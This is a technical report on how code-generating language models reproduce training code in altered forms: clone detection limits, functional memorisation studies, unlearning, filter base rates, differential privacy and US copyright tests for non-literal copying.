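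False alarms remain the biggest obstacle. The studies of homework measure how much more similar a typical copy is to its source than two unrelated programs typically are, but a filter raises a false alarm if even one unrelated file among billions is too similar to the model's output.

SourcererCC's run on the 250 million lines suggests how often a tolerant filter would find a match. Of 4.7 million functions longer than ten lines, 51% had at least one match elsewhere in the collection. Many of the matches were real copies and some were within the same project, so this is not a false positive rate. Programmers wrote that code, but if a model's suggestions resembled other people's functions even a tenth as often, a filter this tolerant would flag about 5% of them, at least five times the share GitHub reports for Copilot's filter.

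## Different code with the same behaviour

The methods described so far compare the form of two pieces of code, even if they first remove names or undo some refactoring. Below the header, which the programmer has often typed already, the longest run that the Type 4 version of the sample function shares with the original is the six tokens `if low <= v <= high`. Removing the names doesn't make it any longer. A filter that looked for runs this short would flag almost everything.

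Two functions can also have nearly the same text but behave differently. Changing `total += v` to `total += 1` in the original alters one token, but the function then returns 1 for any list with a value inside the bounds. The body of this broken version scores 0.92 against the original on BLEU, the overlap score that Ippolito and colleagues used, while the body of the Type 4 version, which gives the right answers, scores 0.26.

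*Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel, 2010) describes a controlled experiment on code that people had written independently to do the same job. A later study, *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?*, reports that the experiment showed traditional clone detectors can hardly find such similarities, though it covered only one Java task.

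Newer detectors try to recognise shared behaviour, and most learn to do this from labelled pairs. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors with small edits that preserve behaviour, such as writing `b > a` instead of `a < b`. In 25 combinations of detector and dataset, the detector started above 90% on F1, a score that combines recall and precision. After all 51 kinds of edit were applied together, 21 of the 25 lost at least 10 percentage points, so these detectors evidently still rely heavily on the code's form. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on whole repositories that AI agents had rewritten. The best detector able to process every pair scored 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

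### Rice's theorem

An alternative is to ignore the text and check whether two functions do the same thing. *EquiBench* (2025), which tests how well language models reason about programs, uses the strict definition, under which two programs are equivalent if they produce identical outputs for all possible inputs.

No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether both behave the same way. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has that property.

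The sample function can show why. Let `program` be any program, and suppose `run` executes it and discards anything it produces.

```python
def delayed_mean(values, low, high):
    run(program)
    return mean_between(values, low, high)
```

If `program` finishes, this function behaves exactly like `mean_between`. If `program` runs forever, the function never returns. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

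Particular cases can still be settled despite the theorem. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, had five language models write proofs of equivalence for 200 pairs of equivalent short programs, in a format that software can check. The programs were in two small languages designed for the test. The best model's first attempt passed for 94% of the pairs. Across all five models, feedback from the checker raised the pass rate from 56% to 80%. The models also had to judge individual claims from their proofs, and they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the software had refuted. Ordinary code would be much harder, because it depends on libraries, files and network services that a proof would also have to describe.

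A check for copies also doesn't need strict equivalence. In Python 3.12 and later, the original sample function averages ten copies of 0.1 to 0.09999999999999999, while the Type 4 version returns 0.1. The two are therefore not strictly equivalent, though hardly any user would care about the difference.

Practical checks therefore usually run both programs on a sample of inputs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one differing output proves that two programs differ, but matching outputs don't rule out differences on untested inputs. The result also depends on which effects of the code the check compares. *A Novel Approach to Detect Unintentional Re-implementations* (2014) describes an early method by Jiang and Su, who cut C programs into random chunks and ran them on random data. The method gave promising results on the Linux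 kernel but did poorly when other researchers tried it on Java. Most of the Java chunks produced no output, and the method ignored side effects such as changes to stored data, so it treated some very different chunks as equivalent.

### Functional memorisation

Meeus and colleagues used a more careful version of this idea to look for functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces what a training function does without reproducing its text. They count a function as counterfactually functionally memorised if the model's version meets three conditions:

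1. It behaves like the training function, with a functional similarity of at least 0.8.
2. Its text differs from the training function's, with a BLEU score below 0.75.
3. A reference model that gets the same prompt does not produce a function that behaves like the original (its functional similarity is below 0.8).

The third condition is the counterfactual one, because it estimates what the model would have written without training on the function.

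Functional similarity is the share of test inputs on which the two functions do the same thing. For a training function *x*, a generated function *x\** and *N* inputs *I*₁ to *I*ₙ:

similarity(*x*, *x\**) = (number of inputs *I*ₖ for which Exec(*x*, *I*ₖ) = Exec(*x\**, *I*ₖ)) ÷ *N*

Exec(*x*, *I*ₖ) is a record of everything an observer could see when *x* runs on input *I*ₖ, including the returned value, any error, printed text, changes to objects, files written and calls to other services. An input can include files and settings as well as the function's arguments. The threshold of 0.8 allows for small differences, such as one version raising an error where the other returns zero.

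Running real functions is difficult because most of them depend on the rest of their project. Meeus and colleagues gave the job to a coding agent, Claude Code, which worked through each function as follows:

1. It read the training function and the file it came from.
2. It designed ten varied inputs, with instructions not to look at the generated versions while doing so.
3. It built an environment in which the function could run, with stand-ins for missing libraries and services.
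4. It ran the training function and both models' versions on every input and compared the records.

A result counted as usable only if the training function ran without error on at least eight inputs, the inputs exercised at least 80% of its lines, and the function did at least two different things. The agent got a usable result for about 90% of functions in most languages and 80% in Rust. Without an agent, one model call to generate the inputs, another to write the set-up code and one retry produced usable results for 12.8% of a set of Python functions, compared with 90.2% for the agent. The scores are somewhat noisy. When the researchers repeated the Python tests with OpenAI's Codex agent, the two agents' scores had a correlation of 0.79.

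The researchers tested four open models on functions of 10 to 50 lines. The reference for each model was a closely related version from before a late stage of training, and the functions came from that stage's data. Each prompt contained up to 250 tokens of preceding code and the function's header, but no description of what the function does.

A small language model selected the functions for logic that an owner might want to keep confidential, such as pricing rules, and accepted only 7% to 10% of the candidates. The rates therefore apply to this selected group and not to code in general.

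| Model | Selected functions that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | 1.0–3.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B (Python only) | 0.3–0.5% |

The ranges for the OLMo models cover Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. The larger model's rate was 3.4% for both C and Rust and half that for Java and Go. All the models memorised between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions nearly verbatim, as measured by a similar counterfactual test, so they copied behaviour at least as often as text.

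Textual and behavioural copying overlapped very little. For OLMo-3-32B, textual similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the behaviour tests flagged. In one case, the training function calculates sales commissions in three Bulgarian cities by looping through stored pairs of sales thresholds and rates. The model wrote a chain of `if` statements with the same cities, thresholds and rates. The two functions matched on 80% of the tests, but the BLEU score was only 0.26. The reference model made up flat rates for cities in the United States.

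Behaviour tests also miss many copies. Of the functions that textual similarity flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original. In one example, the model reproduced a function for fetching book ratings almost word for word (BLEU 0.88) but put a variable name where the original had an API key. That changed the request the function sent, so its functional similarity was zero.

### Memory or a fresh solution

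The main objection to these results is that the model may have solved the problem itself. *Are There Functionally Similar Code Clones in Practice?* (2018) notes that functionally similar clones generally arise independently, and copyright law does not forbid independent creation.

Meeus and colleagues reply that the reference model removes most such cases, since it would usually find an obvious solution too. Reference models reproduced the behaviour of up to 6.3% of functions, and the third condition excludes all of those. The prompts also did not describe what the function should do, which left the model little to reason from.

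But they concede that the reference model is an imperfect control. Ideally, its training would have differed from the main model's only in leaving out the function in question. The main model had also trained on much other material, which made it better at programming. OLMo-3-32B solved 51% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, while its reference model solved 37%. Some of the apparent memorisation could therefore be due to greater skill.

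Some flagged functions are stronger evidence of copying than others. However skilled, a model could not get from the words "city" and "sales volume" to Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv with the right commission rates. Another published example is a rate limiter, which restricts how often a program accepts requests, using a standard algorithm called a leaky bucket. The main model implemented it correctly, while the reference model got the central test backwards. A better programmer would have avoided that mistake without having seen the training function, so this example is much weaker evidence. It would help to know how many of the flagged functions are of each kind.

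The control can also lead to an undercount, because much of the code came from a collection that the OLMo reference models had seen earlier in their training. If a reference model had already memorised a function by then, the third condition excluded it.

### Semantic duplicates

Models are more likely to memorise the text of duplicated code, and Meeus and colleagues asked whether they are also more likely to memorise its behaviour. For each function, they searched OLMo-3-32B's late-stage training data for textual near-duplicates, which share many five-token runs with the function, and semantic near-duplicates, which share few such runs but have a very similar vector. The table gives the averages for Python.

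| How the model reproduced the function | Textual duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| Same behaviour, different text | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

Functions that the model reproduced in a different form had about six times as many semantic duplicates as functions it did not reproduce. In all five languages, the number of textual duplicates was the main predictor of output with similar text, and the number of semantic duplicates was the main predictor of output with the same behaviour but different text. The link with semantic duplicates was weaker. Both links are correlations, and the researchers did not train a model without the duplicates to see whether memorisation fell.

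The explanation is still plausible. A model has more reason to learn rules that appear in dozens of different forms than rules that appear in one function copied many times, because it can learn the copied function's wording instead. The closest semantic duplicates of the commission function all contain similar logic in different forms.

Some of the published examples appear to be common programming exercises, which would explain why they have so many variants. The commission rates match a beginners' exercise from SoftUni, a Bulgarian programming school, and a function that assigns speeding tickets matches one on the practice site CodingBat. The model that selected the functions had instructions to leave out exercises, but it evidently missed some. A filter could not trace such a function to one source, because the code model probably learned the rules from many students' solutions. A real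 trade secret probably has far fewer variants in public code, so the study may overstate the risk for the code that owners most want to protect.

Meeus and colleagues recommend semantic deduplication in addition to the usual removal of textual duplicates. Semantic deduplication removes training examples whose vectors are very close together. They leave the best similarity threshold for this to future research. A loose threshold could remove useful variety, since training on several solutions to the same task probably helps a model learn to program.

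### Training a model to forget

To test remedies for memorisation, the researchers trained OLMo-3-32B further to stop producing 275 Python functions it had already memorised, 65 by text and 210 by behaviour. One method, negative preference optimisation, only lowers the probability of the memorised version. Another, direct preference optimisation, also raises the probability of a replacement.

A utility score measured how much this reduced the model's usefulness. The score combines two coding tests with a measure of how closely the model's output on other prompts still matched its earlier output. The original model scores 100%, and the reference model scores 65%.

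- Negative preference optimisation could bring memorisation down to the reference model's level, but utility fell to about 75%.
- Direct preference optimisation did about the same when the replacements were the reference model's own versions.
- With replacements mostly sampled from the main model itself, utility was about 80% at a comparable level of memorisation.
- With replacements written mostly by a stronger model, which had to use different logic, utility stayed above 90% and memorisation still fell meaningfully.

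All of these methods need a list of the functions to suppress, so they can't help with copies that nobody has found. Behaviour tests may also make a remedy look better than it is, because changing one branch of a function can make it fail most of the tests even if the rest of the memorised logic remains.

### Cheaper checks and the base rate

The agent took about two minutes per function for Python and more than four for Rust, which is far too slow for a filter. It was also given the right training function, which a filter would first have to find.

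Meeus and colleagues therefore tested whether measures that need less computation could replace the agent. Of the 4,510 Python functions with usable results, 89 (1.97%) behaved like the original. With each measure's threshold set to give a false positive rate of 1%, the textual measures had a recall of 26% to 29%. Measures that compare program structure or vectors did only slightly better. The best language model judge, which read both functions and scored how equivalent they were, had a recall of 68%.

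Out of 10,000 such functions, 197 would be true cases and 9,803 would not, so every check would raise about 98 false alarms. The judge would also flag 135 of the true cases, so about 58% of its 233 flags would be correct. The table gives the same calculation for the other measures.

| Check | Recall | True cases flagged (of 197) | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual measures | 26–29% | 51–58 | 98 | 34–37% |
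| Structural measures | 27–34% | 52–66 | 98 | 35–40% |
| Vector similarity | 27–30% | 52–59 | 98 | 35–38% |
| Best language model judge | 68% | 135 | 98 | 58% |

A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be right. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the judge's recall was 49%, which implies that about 91% of its flags would be right. That estimate is uncertain because 0.1% of the functions without matching behaviour is only about four functions.

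The judge's results also varied with the instructions, the model behind it and the data. With other instructions, the same model's recall was as low as 37%. A cheaper model had a recall of up to 60% on these functions but no more than 41% on any other set, and 26% on Rust.

Even a correct flag shows only that two functions behave alike. About 1.0% of the Python functions in this set met all three conditions, roughly half of the 1.97% with matching behaviour. The rest were mostly functions that the reference model could also write or that textual similarity would have caught. If the judge detects both groups equally well, only about 30% of its flags would be for memorised functions in a new form.

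A larger share of the judge's flags would be wrong in a deployed filter than in the study. In the study, each prompt came from a training file, and the judge compared the output only with the function that originally followed. An ordinary suggestion is less likely to reproduce a training function, and a filter would have to compare it with many candidates. If one comparison in 1,000 were a true match, only about 6% of the judge's flags would be correct.

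## How often code models produce near copies unprompted

The 2022 tests on Copilot mostly examined whether someone can get a copy past a filter. How much copied code passes the filter in ordinary use is a separate question, and the answer depends on what models write for people who aren't trying to evade it. If 95 of every 100 copies in ordinary use were long exact matches, a verbatim filter could stop most copying even though it is easy to evade. If only 50 were, half the copies would get through without anyone trying to evade the filter.

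### GitHub's trial of Copilot in 2021

During Copilot's early development, nearly 300 GitHub employees used it in their daily work. Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub, checked how often it quoted its training data and published the results in *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (2021). He looked only at Python, which gave him 453,780 suggestions from 396 "user weeks". A user week is a calendar week in which one employee used Copilot for Python.

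An automatic search first picked out suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with training code. Punctuation marks and brackets counted as words, while spaces and line breaks did not. Code that the user had already typed counted towards the 60 if the match extended into it. An average line has about ten such words, so a match had to cover roughly six lines. The search flagged 473 suggestions, or 0.1%, which Ziegler sorted by hand into five groups:

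- near-repeats of another flagged suggestion
- long repetitive sequences
- standard lists, such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet
- the usual way of doing something that leaves a programmer little choice
- everything else, where the overlap in code or comments was more specific

Ziegler called the last group recitations. Removing the near-repeats left 185 suggestions, of which 41 were recitations. That is one for every ten user weeks (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), or one in about 11,000 suggestions. With repeats included, he estimates that 17% of the flagged suggestions were recitations. A filter using the same rule would therefore have flagged about five suggestions he did not consider recitations for every one he did.

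All 41 recitations matched code in at least ten training files, and 35 matched code in more than 100. Like the matches GitHub reported in 2023, the recitations mostly came near the start of a file. Copilot later stopped making suggestions in nearly empty files, so some of the flagged suggestions would no longer have appeared.

The 60-word rule excludes most renamed copies because names count as words, so a new name ends the matching run. A copy with one renamed variable could qualify only if it had about six consecutive lines without that variable. The sample function has 42 tokens, so it is too short to qualify, and renaming `count` cuts its longest shared run to 17. Ziegler acknowledged that his tool would struggle to detect some copies with an obvious source. His estimate therefore covers only long exact quotations by an early model.

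### Exact and renamed clones of training code

In *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning*, Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022) counted renamed copies as well as exact ones. They took a small model trained on about two million Java methods and fine-tuned it to fill in missing blocks of two to six statements. They then searched the training data for 8,756 of its predictions using Simian, a line-based clone detector.

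In the set-up with the most exact copying, 12.5% of predictions were Type 1 clones. Including Type 2 clones raised the share to about 80%. Both figures fell steeply as predictions got longer. Among predictions of at least five statements, 0.1% were Type 1 clones and about 2.5% were Type 1 or Type 2 clones.

Most of the renamed clones were probably coincidences. Two-statement blocks have few possible structures, so many will match by chance once names are ignored, as short runs did in Gabel and Su's Java projects. When Ciniselli and colleagues removed more near-duplicates from the training data, the Type 1 rate fell but the Type 2 rate hardly changed, which also suggests that most Type 2 matches were coincidences.

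One of their examples shows how a renamed copy can arise by accident. The training data contained a loop that reads categories from a database and adds each one to a list called `categories`. The model wrote the same loop but called the list `catsSrcs`, the name already used in the method it was completing. This loop is so conventional that no one would object to the copying, but a model could adapt a longer passage in the same way.

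Ciniselli and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that tools such as Copilot, which can write whole functions, were very unlikely to copy training code. Their model filled in only about 3% of the code blocks exactly as the programmer had written them, and larger models memorise more.

*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a much higher figure with a stricter definition of a copy. The researchers generated sets of 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens from CodeParrot, an open Python model with 1.5 billion parameters, and counted an output if it contained a Type 1 clone of more than six lines. On average, about 57% of outputs did. The figure was 43% for a version of the model with 110 million parameters.

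Much of the memorised code was boilerplate. Of the 381 memorised snippets examined from CodeParrot's unprompted output, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements. Prompts made from the headers of unfamiliar functions, which are closer to what a programmer types, still produced plenty of licence text, but they also produced more memorised method calls and error handling.

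Yang and colleagues say that their method misses slightly modified copies. They rejected looser matching because it would also flag the stock sequences common in code. Even so, they came across a near copy by another open model, StarCoder, that matched a file on GitHub except for the email address. StarCoder's developers had replaced email addresses in the training data to protect privacy, and the model had apparently memorised the edited version. Cleaning the training data can therefore create near copies, because the output no longer matches the original file at each replacement, which breaks the match a filter looks for.

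Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, measured exact matches and average similarity on the same outputs. They collected 1,000 Python passages that CodeGen-2B could continue exactly when given 100 tokens of context. They then gave several models only the last 50 of those tokens and compared the next 50 tokens each model generated with the original.

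| Model | Exact continuations | Average BLEU | Average BLEU of the rest (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 47.1% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| CodeGen-2B | 30.3% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| CodeGen-350M | 10.1% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 5.8% | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The figures in the last column are correct only if every exact copy scores 1 and the published score is a simple average. On those assumptions, the largest model's inexact continuations seem to have often been close to the original, since their average score was about the same as that of the sample function with two variables renamed. Some of the similarity comes from what ordinary code has in common. GPT-Neo, a general model that reproduced few of the passages exactly, still scored 0.42 on the rest. The 47% is a poor guide to everyday use, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose the passages because they were easy to extract.

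### Similarity to licensed functions

Two other studies started from licensed code and measured how closely models reproduced it. In *CODEIPPROMPT*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave ten models the headers and comments of licensed functions in five programming languages. They used the plagiarism detectors JPlag and Dolos to compare each output with the most similar part of the source file, and kept the higher score. JPlag ignores identifier names, so this method can count copies in which the names were changed.

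The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as potential plagiarism. To choose that threshold, they had nine experienced programmers each judge 200 pairs of programs. At about 0.5, precision and recall against the programmers' judgements were both above 90%.

The headline results give the probability that at least one of 50 outputs scores above 0.5, which was 64% for Copilot, 61% for GPT-4 and 75% for Codex. If the outputs were independent, about 2% to 3% of individual outputs would score above 0.5. This estimate may be too high, because Yu and colleagues used the highest score from ten attempts at each prompt. They also could not exclude functions that a model would have written similarly without having been trained on the source.

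Another experiment used a near-match filter, which checked the similarity score every ten tokens and, if the score exceeded 0.5, went back and made the model choose a different token. No output from CodeParrot then scored above 0.5, but the model's first-attempt success rate on the HumanEval coding test fell from 3.8% to 1.5%. Blocking tokens often pushed the model towards a worse or incorrect solution. A current model would probably recover better, since it is more likely to be able to write the function another way.

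Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, wanted a rule strict enough to rule out independent creation. They compared a model's completions of 10,000 Python functions from its training data with its completions of 10,000 functions that it had almost certainly never seen. Similarity alone did not separate the groups, because the model sometimes reproduced simple unseen functions perfectly. The researchers therefore required all of the following:

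- The original function's body has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, which measures how much the code branches, is above 3.
- The output's text similarity to the original is above 0.6 on at least one of three measures.
- The two share at least one identical comment.

Only 24 completions met this standard, all of them for functions in the training data. On fresh samples, the same model and a second one produced 33 more, again all for functions in the training data. Five developers and three lawyers reviewed those 33 pairs without knowing where the code came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation for 32.

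Xu and colleagues then tested 14 models on 4,187 widely copied functions with explicit licences. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct licence when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 2.17% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.01% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 1.12% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.88% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.02% | 0% (one case) |

The models were worst at identifying copyleft licences, where a mistake has the most serious consequences. Of 25 outputs strikingly similar to copyleft code, they named the correct licence for only two, both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking these models for the licence was no substitute for a filter that looks up the source.

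The similarity threshold tolerates some renaming and editing, but the rule misses any copy that drops or rewords all the comments. One output scored 0.88 for similarity but did not count as a copy, because it shared no comments with the original and the function had too few branches. Xu and colleagues accept that their rule may miss many copies, so 2% is probably an underestimate for this set of functions. That figure is still too high for ordinary code, because every function in the set appeared in at least 16 projects.

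### Current models and coding agents

The models in those studies are now at least two years old. The best recent figures come from *E2E-SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can build whole programs from a specification. Each of its 186 tasks comes from a public repository, so a model may have seen the original code in training. To look for memorised code, the researchers measured 12-gram containment:

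containment = 12-token runs in the agent's code that also occur in the original ÷ all 12-token runs in the agent's code

Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 tasks, or 13% to 16% of the total, and 75% on 8 to 13 tasks. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. All the models worked from the same specifications, so this difference makes it unlikely that the overlap was a coincidence. Programs with heavy overlap didn't always pass their tests, so the agents were not simply reproducing complete working repositories.

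Containment doesn't show whether a verbatim filter would have caught the code. Suppose an agent copies a file but changes one token in every 24. Half of the 12-token runs survive, so containment is 50%, although 96% of the tokens are unchanged. The longest exact run is only 23 tokens, far below the 65-token threshold GitHub has given. Another agent could get the same score by copying half the file exactly and writing the rest itself, and a filter would catch that. Knowing the longest match in each task as well would help.

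Meeus and colleagues report that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a coding test based on real bug fixes, in 2026 after finding that leading models reproduced the original fixes exactly or almost exactly. In this test, as in E2E-SWE, models had to redo work that was already public, which makes copying more likely than in a programmer's own project.

*ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether agents can build AI tools for biology, uses two checks for memorised code. The first measures how much of the agent's code matches the original exactly in runs of at least 25 tokens. Because this can miss rewritten code, a language model also searches the record of the agent's work for several accurate, non-obvious details of the original that the agent could not have found in the papers and data it received. A similar check on ordinary coding sessions could reveal altered copies that exact matching misses.

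No one appears to have published such a check, or any count of near copies in the everyday output of a current assistant. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes two of the obstacles. Developers of code models rarely disclose their training data, and similarity scores may not distinguish a memorised implementation from a programming concept the model has learned.

### Training with differential privacy

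Developers can also try to stop a model from memorising code in the first place. Catal and colleagues tested differentially private training, which limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ by one example, and let *A* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. For any set *S* of possible models, the procedure must satisfy:

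P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. In practice, each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random batch of examples.
2. Calculate separately how each example would change the model.
3. Scale down any change that exceeds a fixed limit.
4. Average the changes, add random noise and update the model.

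The researchers fine-tuned six open code models on 25 recent Python repositories, with and without this protection. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of 3,000 training snippets, generated five continuations of each, and checked whether any matched the next 50 tokens. They excluded snippets the model could reproduce before fine-tuning.

They separated exact memorisation from fuzzy memorisation, which they defined as a CodeBLEU score above 0.85 without an exact match. CodeBLEU averages four measures: BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives keywords more weight, syntax similarity and data-flow similarity. The last two largely ignore names, so this rule allows slightly more renaming than BLEU does. The sample function would score about 0.88 with `count` renamed, which qualifies as fuzzy memorisation, but renaming `total` as well would lower the score to about 0.8, below the threshold.

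Without private training, the models memorised licences most often. Control flow (loops and `if` statements) was prominent among the types of program code they memorised, and most of that memorisation was fuzzy, so a count of exact copies would have missed much of it. The researchers reported a figure of 25.2% for control flow, but this is also its share of the code snippets in their test, so it is probably not a memorisation rate.

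Differentially private training reduced memorisation substantially, even at the weakest setting, an ε of 10. At that setting, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, and the practical benefit must have come from limiting how much each example could change the model and from adding noise. Memorisation of licences fell by about 70%, but they remained the most memorised type of content. This makes sense because the guarantee covers one training example at a time, and a licence that appears in many examples can affect the model many times.

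Private training almost eliminated import statements from the memorised code, but reduced memorised control flow by only about 20%. Most of the memorised control flow was fuzzy rather than exact, so private training may do less to prevent near copies than exact ones. This inference is tentative because Catal and colleagues also found no significant difference in the effect between types of snippet.

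The drawbacks of private training appeared to be small. It made the models slightly worse at predicting unseen code from the same repositories, but had no significant effect on their scores on HumanEval or on 45 problems drawn from the training code. Training time and energy use did not change significantly either. But with only six models, the test used for the coding scores could reach significance only if all six moved in the same direction, so it could easily have missed a modest loss of ability. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how private training would affect a large model trained from scratch.

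### Why the rates differ so much

The table lists the main results. The percentages have different denominators, so ranking them is a poor way to tell which model copies most.

| Study | Prompts | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler | Employees' daily work | Exact run of 60 words, with boilerplate removed by hand | 0.009% of suggestions |
| Ciniselli and colleagues | Java methods with a missing block | Type 1 or 2 clone, at least two statements | About 80% of predictions |
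| Ciniselli and colleagues | The same | Type 1 or 2 clone, at least five statements | About 2.5% of predictions |
| Yang and colleagues | None, or short generic openings | Type 1 clone of more than six lines, including licences | About 57% of CodeParrot's outputs |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | Passages already known to be extractable | Next 50 tokens exactly | 47% of passages for the largest model |
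| Yu and colleagues | Headers and comments of licensed functions | Plagiarism score above 0.5 | Roughly 2% of Copilot's outputs (calculated) |
| Xu and colleagues | Openings of widely copied functions | Similar text and an identical comment | 0% to 2.2% of outputs |
| *E2E-SWE* | Specifications of public programs | More than half of 12-token runs shared | 13% to 16% of tasks for three models |

The source of the prompts probably affects the rate most. A prompt from a training file leads the model towards one particular continuation, while a programmer's own project gives it unfamiliar names and surrounding code. Of these studies, only Ziegler's used prompts from daily work, and its rate was by far the lowest.

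The measured rate of copying depends heavily on the minimum length that counts as a match. Raising that minimum from two statements to five cut Ciniselli and colleagues' Type 1 rate by a factor of 125. The length of the output matters too. A 512-token output has many more chances to contain a six-line match than a one-line suggestion does, so an agent that writes whole files is more likely to include a copied passage somewhere, even if it copies no more per line.

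How a study treats boilerplate can also change its result severalfold. After removing repeats, Ziegler discarded 144 of 185 cases as repetitive or standard code, while Yang and colleagues kept licence notices and imports. Both choices are reasonable. A company that wants to know whether its model stores training data should count licence notices, but a programmer worried about using someone else's work probably doesn't need a warning about a list of prime numbers.

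None of this gives a reliable rate for near copies in everyday use, but the 2021 trial allows a rough guess. Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised passages when they included near copies. If the same ratio applied to GitHub's employees, a verbatim filter would have missed up to one near copy per employee every ten weeks. The true number could be higher, because that count leaves out many renamed copies and any functional memorisation. Each employee received only about 1,150 Python suggestions a week, most of them presumably short. Someone who now has agents writing code all day could receive near copies much more often, even if the rate per line has fallen.

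## When an altered copy still counts as a copy

Passing the filter would show that an output doesn't copy training code only if every copy contained a long exact match with the original and the filter's index included all the training code.

Code may be a copy even if the filter did not flag it. The Type 2 version of the sample function keeps every statement of the original but shares no run longer than 16 characters with it. Even a perfect copy of the function is too short for a strict 150-character rule to catch. Copilot's index covers only public GitHub repositories, while its models also learn from other sources. The filter also may not have run if the user edited the suggestion or the filtering system was down.

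A pass is still some evidence against copying. How much depends on the filter's recall:

odds of a copy after a pass = odds before × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 suggestions are copies and that the false positive rate is 1%. If the filter's recall is 90%, it passes 10 copies and 9,801 other suggestions, so about 1 in 980 of the suggestions that pass is a copy, compared with 1 in 100 before the check. If its recall is 30%, it passes 70 copies, and about 1 in 141 of the suggestions that pass is a copy, which is only a small improvement. No one appears to have published a recall figure for any deployed filter, so we can't say which example is closer to the truth.

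If a user keeps changing the prompt until the filter lets a protected function through, the final output will always have passed. The pass is then even weaker evidence that the output isn't a copy.

### What a match implies

A match is also unreliable evidence of copying. Stock code, such as the React start-up line, matches even when nobody has taken anything that matters. In GitHub's 2021 trial, Albert Ziegler examined 185 distinct matches, each at least 60 words long, and classed only 41 as recitations.

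Independent creation is harder to rule out than a stock phrase, because the code may look distinctive to someone who doesn't know how others have solved the problem. One way to estimate how often independent creation happens is to use Meeus and colleagues' counterfactual test, which is based on what a similar model would have written without training on the code.

Even when the model did copy, the file that the filter found may not be the source. The model's output and that file may both derive from a third project, which is likely for code that appears in hundreds of repositories under conflicting licences. The model may also have copied from another file that the user had open. At first, this was a reasonable suspicion about Tim Davis's sparse matrix code.

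Shared arbitrary details, such as a spelling mistake, are the best evidence of copying. The constant in the Quake function and the comments in Davis's code are therefore more convincing than the length of either match. A filter that drops comments and literals to catch more altered copies also discards some of this evidence.

### Non-literal copying in US law

US courts do not require a copy to be exact. In a 1930 case about a play and a film, Judge Learned Hand wrote that copyright can't be limited to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

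A programmer who sues for infringement must prove that they own a valid copyright, that the defendant actually copied the work, and that the defendant took enough of what copyright protects, a requirement called substantial similarity. Direct evidence is rare, so courts usually infer copying from the defendant's access to the work and from similarities that suggest copying. Someone who copied by accident may still have infringed, but someone who wrote the same code independently has not, however similar it is. Copyright protects the way a programmer expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or any procedure or method of operation.

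Drawing that line is difficult for software, since nearly everything in a program is there to do a job. The best-known method comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992. An Altai programmer who had previously worked for Computer Associates had used its code for about 30% of an Altai program. When Altai's managers found out, they had eight other programmers rewrite the program without access to that code. The court upheld damages for the first version but found that the rewritten one did not infringe. It compared programs in three steps:

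1. **Abstraction.** Describe the original program at several levels, from the individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, remove whatever copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictate (such as compatibility with an operating system), and material in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** Compare what is left with the other program, and consider how important any copied part is to the original as a whole.

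The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, uses a somewhat different procedure but also sets unprotected elements aside before comparing.

At the highest level of abstraction, the sample function averages the values between two bounds. The next level is its method, which is to go through the list once, keep a running total and a count, and then divide. The lowest level is the statements themselves. Filtration removes the purpose and the method. It also removes most of the statements, because almost any programmer would write a running total this way. Little or nothing remains, so a court would probably find that even an exact copy of this function alone doesn't infringe.

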